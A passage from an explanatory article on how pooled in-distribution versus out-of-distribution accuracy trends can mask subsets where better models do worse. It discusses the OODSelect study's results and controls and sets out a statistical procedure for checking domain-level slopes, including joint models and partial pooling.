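| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 62.5% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 0% | 50% | 60% |

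Accuracy on all eight images rises with ID accuracy, but it falls in the three subsets on the right.

The researchers want the subset of a given size S whose accuracy has the lowest correlation with ID accuracy across models, with both accuracies in probits. A benchmark with thousands of examples has far too many subsets to check one by one. They therefore give each example j a selection weight s_j between 0 and 1 and minimize

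correlation(ID accuracy, accuracy on the selected examples) + λ × (S − sum of all s_j)².

The second term penalizes selecting too many or too few examples. If S is 1,000 and the weights sum to 990, the penalty is 100λ. The researchers adjust the weights in small steps with a standard optimizer and repeat the search from different starting points. They run a separate search for every size S, from ten examples up to nearly the whole set.

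A search through thousands of examples could select a subset that only fits chance patterns in the results of particular models. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore split the models at random, using 60% to select the examples, 20% to choose the best search settings, and the remaining 20% to compute the reported correlation. For the chest X-rays, the 1,800 models split into groups of about 1,080, 360 and 360.

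### What the searches found

The researchers call a correlation of −0.3 or below an inverse trend. They applied OODSelect to seven shifted test sets. The chest X-ray models predict whether an X-ray shows any abnormal finding, and are trained on four public collections and tested on a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. PACS tests object classifiers on sketches after training on photos, paintings and cartoons. VLCS combines four photo collections, with one held out for testing. Terra Incognita contains camera-trap photos, with one new location as the test set. The other test sets are two hospitals from Camelyon17 and a set of CivilComments comments. The table shows the largest subset with an inverse trend for each test set, as reported in the paper's appendix, and the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models.

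| Shifted test set | Examples | Correlation, all examples | Largest inverse subset | Correlation in the subset | Rank correlation in the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
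| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Every full test set has a strong positive correlation but contains a subset where the correlation is negative. Only the chest X-ray subset is known to cover more than half of its test set. The CivilComments subset might too, because the next size the researchers tried after 25,000 was 50,000, where the correlation was already 0.98.

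Salaudeen and colleagues computed rank correlations because a few models with extreme accuracies can dominate an ordinary correlation. They report that their conclusions are unchanged, and the two measures agree for the chest X-rays. For hospital 5 and PACS, however, the rank correlation is positive in the same subsets where the ordinary correlation is negative. For most pairs of models, the one that is better on ID data is also better on those subsets, so a minority of unusual models probably produces the apparent decline. If both measures must be −0.3 or lower, the largest subset shrinks to 15,000 slide patches (10%) for hospital 5, 30,000 (23%) for hospital 4 and 20 sketches for PACS. The other four subsets do not change.

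### A mixture sweep for chest X-rays

The searches at different sizes show how the trend changes as the test set admits more of the remaining images. Salaudeen and colleagues compare the selected X-rays with random subsets and with the images that the models misclassify most often:

| X-rays | Share of the full set | Correlation, OODSelect | Correlation, random subset | Correlation, most misclassified |
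|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14% | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | 42% | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | 70% | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | 84% | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 65,000 | 91% | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 71,433 | 100% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The trend changes sign at a subset size of about 60,000 X-rays, or 84% of the images. If accuracy on those images is flat, then by the averaging rule the remaining 16% must account for the entire pooled slope, and their own slope would be about six times the pooled one. This is approximate because the researchers measure the correlation in probits. The strong positive correlation for the full set thus depends on the remaining 11,433 images, on which better models do much better.

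The exact size of the largest inverse subset is uncertain. For 55,000 X-rays, the paper's main text gives a correlation of −0.60, while its appendix gives −0.46 with a margin of 0.14. Both are negative, but the correlation changes quickly with subset size in this range, so a slightly different set of models could change the largest size by several thousand images.

### Controls

Using a smaller test set does not by itself make the correlation negative. Very small random subsets had weaker correlations, such as 0.19 for ten X-rays, but they were still positive.

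The subsets of most misclassified examples are a control for whether OODSelect merely picks out hard images. Their correlations were usually near zero or positive, which shows that difficulty alone does not produce a strongly falling trend. For the 1,000 most misclassified X-rays, the correlation was exactly 0.00, presumably because every model got all of them wrong and accuracy did not vary. But the correlation was −0.44 for the 7,500 most misclassified X-rays and −0.51 for the 500 most misclassified patches from hospital 5, so the hard images overlap to some extent with those on which better models do worse.

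The researchers also selected the examples whose CLIP representations were farthest from those of the training data, but this did not find the subsets where better models do worse. On PACS, the ten most distant images had a positive correlation of 0.52. How unusual an image looks does not determine whether it contains a misleading clue.

Accuracy on a subset might fall as models improve only because similar networks share quirks. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the search across architecture families such as ResNets and vision transformers, for example by selecting images with one family and testing on another. The correlations changed in strength but remained negative in the chest X-ray example. The researchers expect some weakening, since different kinds of network may rely on different shortcuts.

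A final check measured whether searches at different sizes select the same examples. It compared subsets of neighboring sizes on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means each smaller subset lies entirely within the next larger one. The overlap was above chance for all datasets, even though the searches were independent, so the method reliably finds the same examples. But all the searches use the same correctness matrix, so this consistency does not show that the selected images share anything a person could recognize.

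### How many examples really have falling trends

Accuracy can fall on a subset even when it does not fall on most of the subset's examples. In the matrix of eight images, accuracy falls only on G and H. Adding E and F, which every model gets right, doubles the size of the subset and halves its slope, but the correlation remains −1. Adding C as well, on which better models do better, weakens the correlation only to −0.87. The search could therefore return five of the eight images as a subset with an inverse trend, although only two of them have one individually.

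OODSelect minimizes a correlation, which does not depend on the size of the decline, and its objective does not discourage selecting examples with flat trends. Such examples can be plentiful, like the "trivial" images that Meding and colleagues found in ImageNet. Suppose every model labels 27,000 of 30,000 X-rays correctly, and accuracy on the other 3,000 falls by one point for each point gained in ID accuracy. Accuracy on the whole subset then falls by only 0.1 points per point gained, but its correlation with ID accuracy could still be close to −1.

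A small decline in a large subset also puts a condition on the remaining images. Suppose the pooled slope is 0.5 and a subset with 77% of the images has a slope of −0.1. The remaining 23% must then have a slope of

(0.5 + 0.77 × 0.1) / 0.23 = 2.5.

This is possible if ID accuracy varies by 20 points and accuracy on those images rises by 50 points. For example, 30% of all images could have a slope of −1, 47% a slope of 0.5 and 23% a slope of 2.5. The first two groups make up 77% of the images and have a combined slope slightly below zero, even though better models do better on most of the images in that subset.

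Agreement between models also limits how far accuracy on a subset can fall. Suppose the images that a weaker model gets right and a stronger model gets wrong make up at most a share ζ of the test set. On a subset containing a share q of the test set, the stronger model's accuracy can then be lower by at most ζ/q. For the ImageNet models that Mania and Sra compared, ζ was below 9%, and mostly below 5%. If the chest X-ray models were as similar, accuracy on 77% of the images could fall by at most 12 points between any two models, and usually by less than 7. There is no such limit for a subset with 6% of the images, where accuracy could fall from 100% to 0%.

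In Jarvis (2026), *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT News article, study coauthor Marzyeh Ghassemi says the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data", which is a stronger claim than the results support. The percentages correspond to the largest inverse subsets. A correlation of −0.46 means ID accuracy explains about a fifth of the variation between models, so the best model on ID data need not be the worst in the subset. Even if it is the worst there on average, it may still do as well as the others on most of the X-rays.

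### What held-out models can and cannot test

The 60/20/20 split tests whether better models do at least as well on every example, as in the difficulty model. If they did, no subset would have a falling trend among new models, except by chance. The strongly negative correlations on held-out models are therefore good evidence that some examples become harder as ID accuracy rises, for models like those in the study.

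But the researchers chose each subset using results on the same images and held none out. A hospital therefore cannot use the correlation of −0.99 for 30,000 X-rays to predict which of its next 30,000 patients will get worse diagnoses from a better model. To do that, it would need to describe the images on which better models do worse in a way that also applies to new images, such as by diagnosis or type of scanner.

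Salaudeen and colleagues report that chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged central chest area. They also found statistically significant differences between the selected X-rays and the full set in sex, race, medical support devices and the rate of one category of pleural conditions. That rate was 68% in the selected X-rays and 61% in the full set. Of the selected X-rays, 39% had no abnormal finding. Since 68% and 39% add up to more than 100%, the first figure presumably covers only X-rays whose records mention the condition. With tens of thousands of images, even a small difference can be statistically significant, and a seven-point gap does not identify the images on which better models do worse.

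Class balance is another simple thing to compare between a selected subset and the full set. In a two-class task, a model that labels fewer comments "toxic" may gain ID accuracy but lose accuracy on toxic comments. A search could then find a subset where accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises just by selecting toxic comments. Class balance does not explain the chest X-ray result, because the share of X-rays without a finding is nearly the same in the selected images (39%) as in the full set (38%).

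Most of the datasets have no such records. For the ordinary photos, the researchers asked AI models to describe how the selected images differ from the training images. For Terra Incognita, the descriptions included frost, motion blur and glare, which fits the researchers' example of bobcats partly hidden or photographed in infrared. For VLCS, a collection of everyday photos, one description was "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers consider the approach promising but inconsistent. They add that some shortcuts may have no description, since AI systems can predict a patient's race from chest X-rays using features that people have not been able to identify.

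### Wrong labels as a rival explanation

Shortcuts would produce falling trends, but wrong labels do too. In a two-class task, an incorrect label turns an accuracy of y on that image into 1 − y, and a slope of b into −b. If a better model more often identifies a patient's actual condition, it is more often marked wrong on an X-ray with the opposite label.

Even a few such errors can produce a large inverse subset if the search adds flat examples to it. Suppose 500 of 10,000 images have wrong labels, and every model labels another 4,000 images correctly. Together, these images make up 45% of the test set, and measured accuracy on them falls as ID accuracy rises, even though no model uses a shortcut.

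Salaudeen and colleagues argue against label errors by noting that the most misclassified examples rarely had strongly falling trends. This control is not conclusive, because at the smallest subset sizes it selects examples that almost every model gets wrong, and these have no trend. At intermediate sizes, the chest X-ray correlations were negative, as one would expect if some labels were wrong. Kaplun and colleagues addressed label errors more directly by keeping only images whose labels a strong pretrained model confirmed.

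An experiment with vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, provides better evidence on this point. Salaudeen and colleagues tested such models zero-shot, which means that the models had no training on the specific task. The weakest correlations between accuracy on the ID data and on the selected examples were all positive:

| Dataset | Weakest correlation |
|---|---|
| VLCS | 0.62 |
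| PACS | 0.78 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.84 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.94 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.00 |

If wrong labels caused most of the decline, better vision-language models should also have done worse on the selected examples. They did better instead, which makes it more likely that the decline comes from something the other models learned from their shared training data, such as a shortcut. The evidence is weaker in the two-class medical tasks. Vision-language models that know little about tissue or X-rays may differ mainly in how often they give one of the two answers, which would move their accuracy on both sets together if the class proportions are similar in both.

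The same result limits the conclusions about other models. Better models do worse on the selected X-rays if they trained on those particular collections, but not in general. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading the rising trends as a sign that vision-language models are robust. These models are not known to have trained on either set, so both may be unfamiliar to them. But many of the datasets are public, so the models may instead have trained on both.

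### "Often" or "can be"

The preprint by Salaudeen and colleagues makes a stronger main claim than the version published at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The preprint's abstract describes the strong positive correlation as "often an artifact of aggregating heterogeneous OOD examples", while the published abstract says it "can be" one. The results support the weaker wording, because they show that seven widely used test sets with a positive pooled correlation contain subsets in which the correlation is negative. Establishing how often pooling creates the positive correlation would require a rule for when a subset is large, steep and recognizable enough to count, and a representative sample of the field's benchmarks.

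The word "artifact" is also debatable, because the pooled trend correctly describes average accuracy on the pooled examples. Wenzel and colleagues' results suggest a view in which a correlation that holds in aggregate is not spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that this view is too narrow. A link that is common in the real world, such as the one between occupation and gender, will appear in both the training and test data. Models that rely on it will then seem to do well on shifted data, while they do worse for the people whom the link does not fit.

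This reply is strongest when someone can say who those people are. For the chest X-rays, the pleural conditions give the researchers a partial answer. For the Camelyon17 tissue patches, they acknowledge that the shift is difficult to explain without detailed records, but note that the original benchmark does not explain its shifts either. They have released the selected subsets, so other groups can examine the images and train new models on the same data. No independent group appears to have published such a test yet.

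## How to check whether a pooled trend holds for its parts

Checking a pooled trend against its domains requires the result of every model on every test example, because a table of final scores does not show where a model gains or loses. The procedure has six steps:

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the domains | Plans for using the model, recorded metadata | A list of domains and their sizes |
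| 2. Fit a trend in each domain | ID accuracy and domain accuracy of every model | A slope and standard error per domain |
| 3. Fit one joint model | The same accuracies, all domains together | An average slope and each domain's deviation from it |
| 4. Pool partially | Domain slopes, their standard errors and their spread | Steadier domain slopes |
| 5. Search for further groups | Results per example, with metadata if available | Candidate groups to confirm on new examples |
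| 6. Report | The results of the earlier steps | Weights, slopes with uncertainty and sign-flip weights |

### Fixing the domains

Researchers should choose the domains before they look at any model's results, based on where people will use the model or on recorded metadata. In their review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) distinguish between groups fixed in advance and groups found in the data when testing statistically. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only for groups fixed in advance. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) write that many design choices influence the results, and recommend documenting the choices and the reasons for them.

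Dividing a test set finely soon produces very small domains. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It contains 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only six of those 620 are Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, eight have fewer than ten patients. Evaluators often drop such groups or merge them into "other", but a merged group may combine a rising trend with a falling one.

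The necessary size depends on how much the trends of single examples differ. A domain's slope is the average of its photos' slopes, so the choice of photos gives it a standard error of

(standard deviation of the photo slopes) / √(number of photos).

If the standard deviation is 2, the standard error is 0.28 for a domain with 50 photos and 0.063 for one with 1,000. Distinguishing a slope of −0.3 from zero requires a standard error of about 0.15, or about 180 photos. The median iWildCam camera has 194 photos, just above that minimum.

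Related photos provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If the 1,000 photos are 100 bursts of ten nearly identical pictures, the standard error is about 0.2 instead of 0.063. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which treat related examples as a group, and for paired standard errors, which are used to compare two models on the same questions.

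### A slope for every domain

The next step is to plot each domain's accuracy against the same ID accuracy, since slopes measured on different horizontal axes do not average to the pooled slope. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) includes a similar check, with the number of digits in an arithmetic problem on the horizontal axis. The main analysis averages over problems with different numbers of operations before fitting a slope. To see whether a few conditions drove the result, the researchers repeated the fit for each number of operations. With two operations, accuracy fell by 5.4 points per extra digit under one of the two methods compared and by 2.2 points under the other. Each method's aggregate slope is exactly the mean of its slopes for the different numbers of operations.

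A list of correlations cannot replace the list of slopes, because a correlation also depends on how widely models scatter around the line. Suppose ID accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points across models. In a small domain, accuracy falls by 0.6 points for each point of ID accuracy, and the standard deviation around the line is 6.5 points. In a large domain, accuracy falls by 0.1 points for each point of ID accuracy, and the standard deviation around the line is 0.65 points. The correlation is −0.42 in the small domain and −0.61 in the large one, although accuracy falls six times as fast in the small domain.

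Standard errors from regression software can mislead because they treat the photos as fixed. Testing more models shrinks the standard errors, but another 50 photos from the same camera could still give a very different slope. Researchers can account for both sources of uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the models and the photos with replacement and refitting the slope each time.

Noise in ID accuracy also flattens the slopes. With 10,000 ID test images, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.4 points. This hardly matters if the models' true ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, but it can shrink every domain's slope by up to 14% if the standard deviation is only 1 point.

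### One model for all domains

Separate fits do not show how certain the differences between domains are. A joint model does. Let y_id be the accuracy of model i in domain d, xᵢ its ID accuracy and x̄ the average ID accuracy. The joint model is

y_id = a_d + (b + g_d)(xᵢ − x̄) + mᵢ + e_id,

where a_d is the level of domain d, b is the common slope, g_d is the domain's deviation from that slope, mᵢ is a term for model i, and e_id is the remaining scatter. The slope in domain d is b + g_d, so a reversal is a domain where g_d is more negative than −b.

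The model term mᵢ is necessary because a model that lies above the line in one domain often does so in others too. Without the term, the fit treats the results of 100 models in 20 domains as 2,000 independent observations. The table shows the consequences for the earlier example of 20 equal domains, in which both the ID accuracies and the scatter have a standard deviation of 5 points:

| Correlation of scatter between domains | Standard error of the average slope | Standard error of the difference between two domain slopes |
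|---|---|---|
| 0 (assumed when the model term is missing) | 0.022 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.049 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.10 |

If the true correlation is 0.5, leaving out the model term makes the average slope look more than three times as precise as it is. It also makes differences between domains look less precise than they are, because shared scatter cancels when two domains are compared on the same models. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of how well language models' self-assessments predict their performance, uses a model term when it compares types of task because results from the same model are not independent.

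The model terms mᵢ need a restriction because ID accuracy is itself a property of the model, so unrestricted terms could absorb the common slope. The usual solution is to treat the terms as random draws with mean zero, unrelated to ID accuracy. This assumption fails if, for example, pretrained models have both higher ID accuracy and a line of their own. Part of the benefit of pretraining then ends up in b. Giving each family of models its own level avoids this.

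*A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* reports that ecologists commonly let levels vary between groups but force all groups to share one slope, and that letting slopes vary too gives more accurate p-values. In accuracy plots, a shared slope would also hide the reversals that the check is meant to find.

The data limit how much detail the joint model can have. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, points out that with one observation per combination, a real difference in response cannot be told apart from random error. Likewise, a single accuracy for each model in each domain does not show whether a model handles a certain camera well or had a lucky training run. Researchers need several training runs of each type of model to separate the two.

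The common slope b need not equal the pooled slope. In the earlier example of forest, grassland and desert photos, b is 0.68 if the deviations average to zero with domains weighted by number of photos, and 0.17 if they average to zero with domains weighted equally. The joint model can also use probits, but in very small domains a model may label every photo correctly, which gives an infinite probit. Salaudeen and colleagues (OODSelect) limit extreme accuracies before converting them. Fitting the joint model to the counts of correct answers makes such a limit unnecessary.

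### Partial pooling

With many small domains, some slopes will be negative by chance. For 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, recommend a multilevel model, which treats the groups' true values as draws from a common distribution. The model moves each estimate toward the average, and moves noisy estimates further than precise ones, which is called partial pooling.

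Suppose a domain has an estimated slope β with standard error s, the average slope is μ, and the true slopes of the domains have a standard deviation of τ. The partially pooled slope is

(β/s² + μ/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²),

and its standard error is 1 / √(1/s² + 1/τ²). Take β = −0.6, s = 0.3, μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.4. The domain's own estimate gets a weight of 1/0.09 = 11.1 and the average gets 1/0.16 = 6.25. The result is

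(−0.6 × 11.1 + 0.5 × 6.25) / 17.4 = −0.20,

with a standard error of 0.24. On its own, the domain has a 95% interval from −1.19 to −0.01, which just excludes zero. After partial pooling, the interval runs from −0.67 to 0.27. The probability that the true slope is negative is about 80%, so a reversal is likely but not shown.

The same estimate would lead to other conclusions in larger or smaller domains:

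| Standard error of the estimate −0.6 | Partially pooled slope | Its standard error | Probability of a falling trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | 0.10 | Over 99% |
| 0.3 | −0.20 | 0.24 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 31% |

Gelman and colleagues illustrate the method with experiments on SAT coaching in eight schools. The estimated effects ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors between 9 and 18. After partial pooling, they ranged from 5 to 11, and the two negative estimates had become positive. In simulations with small true differences between schools, separate estimates produced at least one statistically significant comparison in 47% of runs, and only 63% of the significant comparisons had the right sign. The multilevel model did so in 5% of runs, and 89% of its significant comparisons had the right sign.

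Partial pooling can also shrink real reversals. Suppose 18 domains have a true slope of 0.6 and two have a true slope of −0.6. The average is 0.48 and the standard deviation is 0.36. If one of the negative-slope domains has a standard error of 0.3, its estimate moves on average from −0.6 to −0.16. A normal distribution describes these slopes poorly because they form two clusters. If the two domains with negative slopes are the only ones with infrared photos, including photo type in the model would pull their slopes toward each other instead of toward the other 18.

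The spread τ is also hard to estimate from a few domains. In the eight-schools data, the single best estimate of τ is zero, which would mean the effect is the same in every school. Gelman and colleagues therefore average over the plausible values of τ. Reports should show the separate slopes alongside the partially pooled ones, so that readers can see how much the partially pooled slopes depend on the assumptions.

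The method also works for levels of accuracy. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar model to reduce the noise from tasks with few questions. Herlihy and colleagues use a regression to share information between related groups, and their estimates were considerably more accurate than estimates made separately for each group, especially for small groups. According to *Model-based metrics* (2021), sharing information makes the estimates for different groups correlated, which complicates comparing them. A comparison of two domains should therefore use the uncertainty of their difference and not just check whether their intervals overlap.

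### Searching for reversals

A planned list of domains may omit the group that matters. Automated searches can suggest others, but they look for different things:

| Search | What it needs | What it returns | Limitation on a shared test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend comparison (Alipourfard and colleagues) | Recorded attributes | Attributes that change the typical direction of a trend | Misses reversals in a minority of groups |
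| Non-redundant reversals (Yang and colleagues) | Attributes with a fixed set of values, yes-or-no outcomes | Full Simpson reversals without duplicates | Finds none between models when the groups depend only on the images |
| Trees | Recorded attributes, a performance measure | Separate groups with a rule for each | Depends on what the metadata contain |
| Outcome-based selection (OODSelect) | Results of many models | A list of examples | Gives no rule for new examples |

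Alipourfard and colleagues tested their search on answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The eleven recorded variables gave 110 pairs of a trend variable and a grouping variable, and the search flagged seven. In one of these pairs, answers written later in a session seemed more likely to be accepted as the best answer, but among sessions of equal length they were less likely to be accepted. The pooled trend is misleading because only long sessions have a fifth or sixth answer, and answers in long sessions are more likely to be accepted in general.

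This mechanism cannot operate when all models label the same examples, but the search could still flag an accuracy plot if most domains had falling trends. If 15 domains rise and five fall, the search reports nothing because the average sign is positive, as in the pool. Listing every domain with a credible falling trend makes more sense for accuracy plots. The choice of groups for numerical attributes, such as image brightness, also matters because narrow ranges contain too few examples for a clear trend and wide ones mix unlike examples.

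Yang and colleagues' algorithm compares two sets of records, such as the results of two models, and checks whether the comparison reverses in every subgroup. Such a reversal cannot happen on a shared test set split by image attributes, so failing to find one does not show that the trend holds in every subgroup. The algorithm is more useful when the models were tested on different mixtures of examples.

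Its output can also be too long to read. In health records of 253,681 people with 35 attributes, it found 1,464,250 reversals, or 1,065,189 after merging duplicates. Ignoring groups with less than 0.1% of the records roughly halved the running time but also removes small domains. The researchers tested each reversal 10,000 times by flipping the labels of 5% of the records involved. Reversals in larger groups persisted more often. This test measures sensitivity to errors in the data, not whether a reversal would appear in new data.

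*Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) uses decision trees to split the data repeatedly by recorded characteristics and find the groups where a model's performance differs most. The same method could find reversals by comparing the photos' slopes instead of the model's performance. It would describe each group with a rule, such as "infrared photos taken in winter", that also applies to new photos.

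Without useful metadata, the remaining option is outcome-based selection. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend OODSelect as a robustness check for every new benchmark of shifted data. Training the many models it requires takes a lot of compute, but only has to be done once per dataset.

### Why a found group needs new examples

Groups found by searching for unusual trends tend to look more unusual than they are. Suppose every photo in a domain has a true slope of 0.5, but chance differences between the tested models give the measured slopes a standard deviation of 1. The 10% of photos with the lowest measured slopes would average about −1.3. If their slopes were measured again with new models, the same photos would average about 0.5.

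Now suppose instead that the photos' true slopes differ, with a standard deviation of 1, for reasons unrelated to anything recorded. The tenth of photos with the lowest slopes would again have an average slope of −1.3, and testing new models on them would give the same result. But new photos from the same camera would still have an average slope of 0.5. Testing new models can therefore show whether a decline on particular photos is real, but finding out whether it will recur in use requires new photos.

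The simplest way to test a rule that defines a group on new photos is to search for the rule in one half of the test set and measure the group's slope in the other. Bi and colleagues note that rare groups may be missing from one half. They also warn that a separate sample does not remove all bias if researchers choose a claim from many candidates after seeing the results. Researchers should therefore write down the rule before they look at the second half, and report how many rules they tested.

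### Interpreting a domain that differs

Even a well-confirmed difference between domains may not come from a flaw in the model. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris et al., 2025) shows that even the best possible model generally performs differently across groups whose data differ. For example, if the available information allows at most 90% accuracy in one group and 60% in another, a model can be equally accurate in both only by doing worse than it could in the first.

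Label errors can also flatten a domain's slope. If 30% of the labels in a two-class domain are wrong at random, a true accuracy of y is measured as 0.3 + 0.4y. The measured slope is then 40% of the true one, even if models improve as much there as in other domains.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest controlled evaluation. For each group, they reweight the whole population so that some characteristic has the same distribution as in the group. If the group's performance then matches that of the reweighted population, the characteristic explains the difference. Suppose that at two hospitals, accuracy has a slope of 1.2 on tumor slides and −0.2 on normal slides. If half the slides at the first hospital and a fifth at the second show tumors, the overall slopes are 0.5 and 0.08. Giving both hospitals the same share of tumor slides removes the difference. The second hospital's slope still matters, though,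 because better models would bring almost no gain in accuracy there.

Which characteristic to control for depends on what causes the groups to differ, and the data alone often do not show the cause. In experiments with United States census data, controlling for people's recorded characteristics explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups when models predicted income than when they predicted public health insurance. Controlling for a characteristic can also hide a model's weakness. If a model performs poorly on a type of case because it saw few such cases in training, controlling for the type makes the group difference disappear without improving the model.

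Selection bias is harder to repair. If a hospital contributes only slides that its pathologists found easy to label, its measured slope describes only those slides. Pfohl and colleagues show that comparisons between groups may then be invalid unless researchers make explicit assumptions about how the data were selected.

### What to show beside the pooled line

A report on a pooled trend should give the weight and slope of every domain, together with the sign-flip weight of any domain with a falling trend. For the invented animal photos, the table would look like this:

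| Domain | Photos | Weight | Slope | 95% interval | Sign-flip weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 7,000 | 70% | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 | None |
| Grassland | 2,000 | 20% | 0.30 | 0.21 to 0.39 | None |
| Desert | 1,000 | 10% | −0.80 | −0.92 to −0.68 | 51% (47% to 55%) |
| All photos | 10,000 | 100% | 0.68 | 0.64 to 0.72 | |

The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of photos, assuming that photo slopes within each habitat have a standard deviation of 2. If the ratio of forest to grassland photos stays the same, the average slope of those two habitats is 0.844, and the pooled slope changes sign when desert photos make up 0.844 / (0.844 + 0.80) = 51% of the mixture. Users can compare this figure with the share of desert photos in their own mixture.

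With only three domains, there is too little information about how much the slopes vary for partial pooling to add much. With dozens of small domains, the table should include a column for the partially pooled slopes. The report should state how researchers chose the domains and which searches they ran. It should also include each model's result on each example, so that others can apply their own weights and divisions.

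Barocas and colleagues point out that evaluations that report results by group can help or harm people, including the people whose data is used. Metadata on race, health or location may be needed to find a reversal but too sensitive to release. In that case, the data holder can publish domain sizes, slopes and standard errors without the records, as long as the groups are large enough to protect individuals.
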